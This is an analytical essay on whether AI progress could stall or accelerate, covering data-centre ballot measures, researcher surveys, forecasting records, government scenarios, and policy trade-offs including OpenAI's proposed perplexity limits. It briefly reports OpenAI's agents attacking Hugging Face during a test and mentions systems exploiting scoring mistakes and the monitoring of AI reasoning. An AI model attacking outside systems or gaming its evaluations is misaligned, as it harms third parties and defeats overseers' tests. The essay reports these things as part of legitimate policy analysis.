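Local voters can block expansion even when developers have the money and want to build. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on dozens of measures about data centres. *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (Chen, 2026) cites a count in which 46 of the 47 measures decided so far that year favoured tighter limits, though other trackers give somewhat different totals. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects (Thornton and Ford, *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*). A data centre was already under construction there, and the mayor had defended it as a source of tax revenue.

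Some of the measures are strict. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Ohio, campaigners want a 2027 vote on a constitutional amendment against sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports. That limit is one-fortieth of the power a one-gigawatt campus draws.

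Local bans have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 of them have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. This comparison leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Developers can move to another town, but statewide restrictions would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centre projects until the state has more thorough regulation.

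Grid rules can have a similar effect without a vote. In 2022, Ireland's grid operator in practice stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin because it doubted it could supply them. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut power to new large users in an emergency. A data centre with its own power plant can avoid some of these limits, but residents may oppose the plant too. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where a company had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant to supply a neighbouring data centre, nearly 77% of voters approved a ban on data centres in the city.

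Large sites take about two years to build, so restrictions adopted now would mainly reduce capacity opening from late 2028. By then the leading developers may already use most of the world's AI chips, in which case they would need new data centres to keep growing.

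## What surveys, forecasters and expert panels expect

Surveys of AI researchers rarely ask about a stall directly. They usually ask whether current methods can produce AGI, or when AI will match people at some set of tasks. Many researchers doubt that current methods are enough for AGI, but most still expect AI to reach human level within a few decades, and some within a few years. International panels and government studies treat a stall as possible without saying how likely it is.

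### Doubts about scaling

The most quoted figure comes from a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Under an earlier name, the association hosted the 1984 panel on a possible AI winter. According to The Decoder, 24 experienced researchers led by the association's president, Francesca Rossi, worked on the study from summer 2024 to spring 2025. They also surveyed 475 people, 67% of them from universities and 53% from North America.

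The survey asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and that only 19% of respondents worked for companies. The question covered all current approaches, though people often quote the result as a verdict on language models. The survey did not ask when AGI would arrive, so someone who expected a new method to produce it by 2030 could have answered "very unlikely".

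The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. The study pointed out that AI systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory for events that people have. If training models to reason with reinforcement learning is a new approach, the 76% may have been right about scaling even though progress continued.

Some researchers doubt that current methods are enough for AGI but still expect it soon. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three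 to five, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18.4% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough to come soon. The sample is too small to represent the field.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts asked in which year there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

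The combined answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes its questions as nearly identical to those in earlier rounds, so new wording probably does not explain the change up to 2023.

When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The two dates should be close, because a machine that could do every task could also do every job. AI Impacts does not know why they are so far apart, although it thinks differences in definition and wording account for part of the gap. Because the forecast can shift by half a century depending on the question, it is weak evidence for or against a stall.

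These dates are also compatible with a stall, since a researcher who expected no gains from 2028 to 2033 could still answer 2042. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gives its date assuming that science continues undisrupted. Respondents may have taken this to exclude a war or a collapse in funding, either of which could cause a stall.

The results were old by the time AI Impacts published them in September 2026. By February 2026, the best models' time horizons were about 18 times as long as when the researchers answered. People at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents.

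Dates from different surveys are hard to compare because the surveys define human-level AI differently. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports their 2012–2013 survey, which asked about a less demanding level than AI Impacts did. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a demanding definition when it surveyed its panel in April and May 2026.

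| Respondents | What AI must be able to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts, 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 50% chance by about 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | 80% chance before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
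| Cybernews' researchers, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists, 44% expect it within five years |

The institute's date of 2050 assumes that most of its expert panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The median expert put the chance of this at 80%, so someone who gave the median answer for both the chance and the date would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of that, or 40%. The split in the Cybernews poll suggests that experts could take years to agree. The institute's superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a slightly earlier date of 2047.

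The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel whose members make forecasts over three years. In an earlier round, they estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world looked most like a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. On average, experts expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid. The institute first described such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but corrected this after readers objected. A forecaster could be almost certain of moderate progress and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it slow. In the slow scenario, AI still became a capable assistant that could do basic research tasks, so even that scenario was not a stall.

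The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2028 for AGI, which he had moved to about 2030 by the end of that year. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months. Forecasts that rely heavily on a recent trend will change whenever the trend does. A median date also doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks a stall is. One person with a median of 2030 might put most of the remaining probability on 2031 to 2035, while another might put it on AGI taking decades because progress stalls first.

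### Panels and scenarios that include a stall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, considers three courses plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because of shortages of data or energy. It could also continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. The experts give no probabilities, so the range shows only that they could not rule out any of the three.

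In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, divided the same range into four scenarios: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, the systems of 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up, lack robustness and depend on people for instructions and context. If it continues, AI can do many computer-based jobs that take people a month. The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible.

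Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, based on work it did in 2023. In the one called "AI Disappoints", developers run into technical problems and the best systems are only just moving beyond the generative AI of 2023. Businesses struggle to use them, and investors start looking for the next big thing. That level of capability is already out of date, because AI agents were doing research tasks by 2026. Disappointed investors and slow adoption remain plausible, since neither requires capability to have stopped at the 2023 level.

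Officials use such scenarios to test whether a policy would work in very different futures, so a stall in one of four scenarios does not mean that a stall has a 25% chance. The stall in both studies also starts from the technology of the time. A stall that began in 2027 would leave the world with much more capable AI than either study describes.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) looks mainly at the past. According to AI100, a committee recruits a new panel for each report to answer the same standing questions. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel, whose 12 members included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. The panel warned that scaling is short of new data and affordable compute, which led Constantin to report that scaling is "running out of road". *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's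 12 main conclusions. In the final one, the panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, which is hard to read as a forecast of a stall.

The panel's judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way" is about returns on investment, not capability. The panel also found that AI investment had surpassed earlier booms and that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. Stanford's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* finds that capability has not levelled off. That is compatible with the panel's warning, which was about scaling, not every way to improve models.

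### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise is weak evidence, but across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%. The institute thinks the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

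AI Impacts' respondents also seem to have been too cautious about some specific skills. In 2023 they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. By 2026 the agents in Chen and colleagues' alignment study were designing training methods and using them on small models. An early success does not make a 50% forecast wrong, but it fits the wider pattern of overly cautious forecasts.

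Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have more often been too high than too low. Radiology is the best-known case besides the carmakers' missed dates for self-driving cars. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, partly because radiologists also talk to patients and doctors, and because AI programs often covered only a single condition each.

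More recent data show the same gap. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, while the share of businesses using agents stayed in single digits. Some of the rise may not be real because the test has known flaws, but adoption was clearly far behind.

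Spending on AI is an exception, because even optimists guessed too low. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee (2025) gave a 75% chance that five large technology companies would invest more than $500 billion in 2026. Four of them now expect to invest $720–740 billion. He also gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their revenue goals. Anthropic's goal was $15 billion for the year, and it earned more than twice that in nine months. Customers were buying AI much faster than expected, even where its effects on jobs or profits were hard to find.

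The two kinds of error may partly reflect who made the forecasts. Researchers and superforecasters made most of the cautious predictions about tests, while many of the bold predictions about products came from executives with products to sell. Past underestimates of benchmark progress are a reason to expect test scores to rise faster than the median expert predicts. They are a much weaker reason to expect faster change than predicted in work that takes years to reorganise, and they would not help predict a stall caused by a sudden loss of funding.

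## How a stall and a takeoff call for different research and policy

If AI progress is about to stall, governments and research funders have years to train people, build institutions and look for new methods. If a takeoff is near, they have to rely on tools and rules they can put in place within months. Nobody can yet rule out either, so they need to divide their effort between preparing for both and decide in advance what evidence would make them shift it.

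### What each prospect makes urgent

Much of the disagreement about AI policy comes from different expectations about speed. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, observes this in the debate about whether to slow AI down. Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* offers a way to make those expectations explicit. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries and robotics, how many years of progress, at the old pace, would those fields make each year? If the answer is hundreds, a country with a six-month lead in AI could have weapons that are centuries ahead, but if it is one or two, the lead matters far less.

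The table compares a stall and a takeoff with steady progress, in which capability keeps rising at about its present rate but AI research does not accelerate itself.

| | Stall | Steady progress | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Theory and methods that would also apply to a new kind of AI | Testing and repair of each new generation | Monitoring and control of AI systems that do AI research |
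| Capability research | New methods that need less data | Reliability and lower cost | Limits on how fast developers automate their own research |
| Regulation | Rules for AI already in use | Rules that officials update with each generation | Powers to inspect or halt development at short notice |
| Public funding | Basic research that private investors abandon | Independent testing and stronger defences | Emergency testing and protection of vital services |
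| Labour policy | Help for workers as existing AI spreads | Retraining and insurance against lost wages | Income that does not depend on having a job |

Some of these priorities conflict. A method that learns from much less data could end a stall, but it could also speed up a takeoff. Public money for basic research is needed most when private funding disappears, as it did in earlier AI winters, and least when companies already spend hundreds of billions.

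Labour policy depends less on takeoff than the table suggests. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel interviews Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who expect AGI after 2045. They don't expect an explosion in AI research, but they do expect explosive economic growth. Besiroglu compares the idea of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", even though changes in farming, transport, law and finance may have mattered just as much. If they are right, workers could face enormous changes without a takeoff.

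Jobs would keep changing in a stall too, because existing AI abilities would probably get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better chips and algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a workload that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If algorithms also stopped improving, better chips alone would reduce the cost only to about $88 million. Employers could still automate more work, but mostly work that AI could already do at a higher price.

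### Should safety work assume a takeoff?

Some people argue that safety researchers should plan for a fast takeoff even if it is not the most likely outcome. If little time is left, their work now could affect the result, and few others will have time to help. If decades remain, later researchers can do much of the work with a better understanding of the systems.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, suggests a similar motive in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He noticed that some colleagues said dangerous AI was at least 50% likely to come from something quite different from language models, yet talked and worked as if language models were the only route. His charitable explanation is that they focus on the language-model route because it is "more urgent and tractable", and his less charitable one is that they don't really believe the odds they state.

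The opposing argument is that many valuable investments take years to produce results. A doctoral student who starts now may need five years to finish. A new inspection agency needs a law, a budget and experienced staff. Such investments achieve little if a takeoff comes in two years, but they could matter a great deal if it comes in twenty. A funder who starts late cannot easily make up the lost time.

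An example shows when each side is right. All the numbers are invented, because surveys do not give reliable probabilities for these outcomes. Payoffs are measured in points of benefit per $1 million spent.

| Type of work | Takeoff | Steady progress | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick: monitoring tools, security | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Slow: basic science, training, institutions | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a funder gives a takeoff a 20% chance, steady progress 60% and a stall 20%. The expected benefits are

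- Quick work: 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.0
- Slow work: 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4

Slow work comes out narrowly ahead. If the chances are 40% for a takeoff, 45% for steady progress and 15% for a stall, quick work comes out ahead by 5.5 to 3.55. As long as steady progress stays three times as likely as a stall, quick work is better whenever the chance of a takeoff is above about 23%. It can therefore be right to plan for a takeoff even when it is the less likely outcome.

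That result depends on how much anyone could achieve during a takeoff. If events moved so fast that quick work brought only 3 points of benefit instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 58%, and even someone who saw a 50% chance of a takeoff should prefer slow work. People who want safety research to assume a takeoff therefore have to show both that time is short and that the work would help during a takeoff.

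Few funders should put everything into one kind of work, because the first million dollars usually achieves more than the hundredth. If benefits grow only with the square root of spending and the chance of a takeoff is 40%, the best split is about 71% for quick work and 29% for slow work. Timing also matters, because monitoring tools for today's models may be out of date in three years, when people who begin training now will only just be ready to help.

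### Resilience or restricted access?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against emergency measures in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which changed society enormously but was nothing like a separate species (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They expect AI's largest effects to take decades because adoption is slow, so they aren't predicting a stall in capabilities.

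In the outline that Stephens, in *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes, they make reducing uncertainty a leading policy goal and resilience the main answer to catastrophic risk. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that good defences require
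- taking steps that help whatever AI turns out to be
- taking steps that assume people remain in control of it.

The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading by restricting who can build or use them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this would be burdensome and fragile. They say AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep capabilities scarce, a government would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit the movement of researchers. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

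Kapoor and Narayanan support this with examples from earlier technologies. The US government once limited exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and officials later reversed those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Automated programs have also, for years, found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, but defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, as when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years.

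The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. He points out that AI models develop abilities their developers did not predict, and thinks this can justify stopping a company from selling a product. Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions, but ask for stronger justification when a measure comes before any demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They regard US export controls on chips as modest, and accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

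Their argument about jobs does not apply to misuse, as they acknowledge, because an attacker can use AI right away even if a hospital takes years to adopt it. The case for resilience depends instead on whether defenders can keep up, which depends on the pace of progress. In a stall, a few months of restricted access could give defenders enough time to fix most of the flaws that existing models can find. In a takeoff, a much more capable model might arrive before they had finished.

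Resilience also needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for competence at these. A restriction on a few companies is much faster to impose. Neither approach to public access covers every risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so limits on public releases would not have stopped them. Preventing such incidents requires internal controls at the developer.

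Some critics think the debate about jobs misses the point. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the two are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That might be a good reason to prepare for larger changes, but it does not show that restricting access would work.

### What failed warnings cost

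Leicht argues that a plateau would discredit earlier warnings, which he calls the "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. This applies most to people who predict an imminent takeoff. For example, people who forecast that the next language models will help terrorists make biological weapons would lose credibility if the models turned out to be of little use for that.

Some loss of trust would be reasonable. Suppose one adviser gives a 90% chance of a takeoff by 2030, another gives 25%, and a minister starts out trusting them equally. The first adviser has then given a 10% chance of no takeoff, and the second 75%. If no takeoff comes, the minister should lower the chance that the first has the better model of AI from 50% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.75), or about 12%. That outcome would not discredit the second adviser's warning, but a minister who remembers only that both warned of a takeoff may distrust both.

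Leicht therefore advises advocates to say openly that progress may plateau and to propose policies that would still make sense if it did. But a warning with many qualifications may not persuade anyone to act. Too much caution can also damage credibility, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast test scores would rise. One way to avoid this is to warn about a capability rather than a date. A statement such as "if models can carry out cyberattacks without help, power companies need these defences" remains useful whether models gain that ability next year or in 2040.

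### Why a stall would not make AI safe

If language models stalled, we could infer little about the safety of whatever came after them. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. But he thinks another method will eventually get there, and that 10 or 20 years is more than enough time for researchers to invent and scale up techniques that hardly exist today. He cites the human brain as evidence that such a method is possible, and expects that people will one day be able to run its algorithms on computers. Readers cannot assess his reasons for doubting language models, which he keeps private because they could help someone build dangerous AI sooner, but his point about later methods does not depend on them.

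In June 2026, Byrnes added that he regretted using the word "plateau". He now thinks language models may keep getting better at some things while always lacking others that transformative AI needs. He compares them to the chess program Stockfish. Version 18 easily beats version 17, which easily beats version 16, but none of them will take over the world, and all would be stuck at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. Rapid gains on benchmarks are compatible with his view.

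Byrnes thinks a pause on very large training runs would probably be good if language models led to transformative AI, but counterproductive if a different method did. Researchers who could not scale up existing models might work more on new algorithms, and he thinks the lack of these is the main obstacle to the other method. This argument assumes that scaling and algorithm research compete for the same people and money, which he presents as a guess.

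He would prefer researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to transformative AI, though he expects this to gain only a little time. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that a stall was ending.

Chips could make that ending abrupt if computing power builds up before anyone has the method that makes full use of it, which is called a hardware overhang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a similar case in the 1990s, when the World Wide Web spread quickly because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place. Leicht illustrates the risk by imagining that developers had invented language models when computing was 100 times cheaper. At the present gain of 49% a year in performance per dollar, a 100-fold improvement would take about 11.5 years.

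A shorter stall could still build up a large overhang, depending on investment. The table extends the earlier example, in which the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled in a year, to a five-year stall with flat or falling spending.

| Annual spending on chips during the stall | Stock after five years |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 times as large |
| Falls by half | 7 times as large |
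| Falls by 90% | 2.3 times as large |

A stall that followed a financial crash would therefore leave a much smaller overhang than one in which companies kept buying chips to serve customers. The stock of chips would also matter less if the next method needed different hardware, or if serving existing customers used most of the chips. Byrnes thinks a new method might need very little computing power, because he estimates that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than a single good AI chip. If so, the overhang already exists, but estimates of how much computation the brain does are uncertain.

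Genewein and colleagues describe another way more chips could matter during a stall. If individual models stopped improving near human level, developers could still run millions of copies and organise them into groups, as companies organise people. The groups might do things no single model could. It is unclear whether this would work for most research or only for problems that divide easily into parts.

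### Research for a time when scaling reaches its limits

*From AGI to ASI* also includes a research agenda for both a stall and a takeoff. Genewein and colleagues describe ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as AI more capable than large organisations of people. They list seven possible bottlenecks and say it is hard to tell which would halt progress for years and which would only slow it.

One of these is the abstraction barrier. The researchers think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If today's models have a similar limit, more text and chips would not remove it. AI would have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them by experiment, so its progress would be limited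 by how long the experiments take. This is a thought experiment, since nobody has trained a large model this way.

Another is the evaluation problem. Developers need tests that are fast enough to guide training and that measure general ability beyond the human level. Without them, systems may learn to exploit scoring mistakes, or stop improving because the scores no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones. The report suggests having models compete with each other, having AI write the tests, and measuring how well a model compresses many kinds of data.

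To prepare for a change of method, the researchers want to study what today's systems lack for clues about what might replace them. They also recommend theoretical work that would apply to any kind of AI. They start from Universal AI, a mathematical description of the best possible general agent, which sets an upper limit on what any real system could do.

Such theory takes a long time to develop and may not prove useful. Genewein and colleagues consider real changes of method almost impossible to predict, and admit that theoretical limits may reveal little about practice. For example, chess has too many possible games for any computer to play provably perfectly, but chess programs still beat every human. But such work would keep its value if developers abandoned language models.

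### Pachocki's proposal to limit development by perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits on how capable their models can become until safety tools improve. Developers would measure progress largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 and the one after that 1/8. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, so the perplexity, its reciprocal, is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity, is the loss in scaling laws. The table converts Pachocki's figures, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

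| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

OpenAI took these measurements on internal code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that specific benchmarks soon become too easy, while perplexity remains informative. He says nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the sudden progress in mathematics, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. Developers would therefore agree not to pass a certain score until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such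 as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

A limit of this kind could appeal both to people who expect a stall and to people who expect a takeoff. It would impose almost no burden in a stall, because models would never reach it, and it would apply early in a takeoff. It would also cover gains from better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss.

The main weakness of perplexity as a measure is that it covers only part of what makes a model capable. Pachocki points out that reasoning before an answer greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Anyone who had relied on perplexity alone would have seen a stall in those years, even though time horizons rose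 from minutes to hours. Developers who reached a perplexity limit could put their effort into reinforcement learning and keep improving their models.

The scores are also hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its models, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could make this comparison only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies divide text in the same way. Zvi relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. If a limit depended on a single dataset, a developer could stay above it by leaving material similar to the test data out of training.

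Nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could reach. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable error if that floor were 0.65, but only a sixth if it were 0.40. Pachocki expects each small gain near the floor to bring a larger increase in ability, so people could wrongly take a flattening curve as a sign of safety just as models became more dangerous.

The proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also leaves open what the safety milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. The pauses of 2026 showed that a developer can stop training on its own, but a common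 limit would require rivals to trust each other's measurements.

### Measures that help in all three cases

Some policies are worth having whatever happens to AI progress. Leicht mainly recommends giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field, since officials who understand AI can respond to a plateau or to a sudden advance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses similar reasoning to describe a strategy for the United States called "Freedom of Action". Because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold, the strategy aims to keep options open by investing in safety and better tools for understanding the most capable systems.

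Kapoor and Narayanan identify several measures that both sides of their debate support, including transparency, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Hospitals, schools and power grids need better cyber defences even if no new model appears. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI. Governments could design unemployment benefits that automatically become more generous when an occupation loses many jobs. Such benefits would cost little if AI spread slowly and would need no new law if it spread fast.

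### When to change the plan

Governments and funders can write down in advance which observations would make them move money or use new powers. Genewein and colleagues recommend models that identify thresholds that distinguish different futures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a useful method, which fits several possible curves to past data and compares how well each predicts results not used in the fitting. In April 2026 this gave strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

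A threshold has to be larger than the error in the measurement. Epoch AI estimated GPT-5.2 Pro's ECI score at 155.1, with an interval from about 153 to 157. At 14 points a year, the best score should rise by only 3.5 points in three months, so one quarter with little gain would be weak evidence of a slowdown. A gain of less than 4 points in a year would be much stronger evidence. The thresholds in this table illustrate how such a plan could work.

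| Observation | Likely meaning | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| The best ECI score rises by less than 4 points in a year, and time horizons also level off | A marked slowdown, possibly a stall | Fund new methods and safety theory, but keep testing teams together |
| Training compute falls sharply and gains fade about a year later | A shortage of money or chips, not of ideas | Protect research groups and track unused chips |
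| A new method matches leading models with a tenth of the data or compute | An abrupt end to a stall | Test the method before developers scale it up |
| AI completes whole research projects without help, and progress doubles in speed again | The start of a takeoff | Use powers to inspect or pause development |

No single measure is reliable enough to trigger a large change. METR (2026) warned in July that most benchmarks of AI research either have no human score for comparison or have one for only a fixed amount of working time. The benchmark problems are also often simpler than those at leading laboratories, so agents might do well on them without being able to improve the best algorithms. A trigger also works only if someone outside the company can see the relevant data, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Anthropic did not let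 METR assess how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

The evidence needed for each change should also depend on how hard a mistake would be to reverse. If a government delays training for two months because it wrongly concludes that a takeoff has begun, developers can resume with the chips they already have. But a government that closes its testing institute because it wrongly concludes that AI has stalled may need years to recruit another expert team. Governments should therefore act on early signs of a takeoff, but wait for a year or more of consistent evidence before concluding that AI has stalled. They would also need to pass laws authorising a rapid response in advance, because a 12-month takeoff would end before a parliament that takes 18 months to act could respond.
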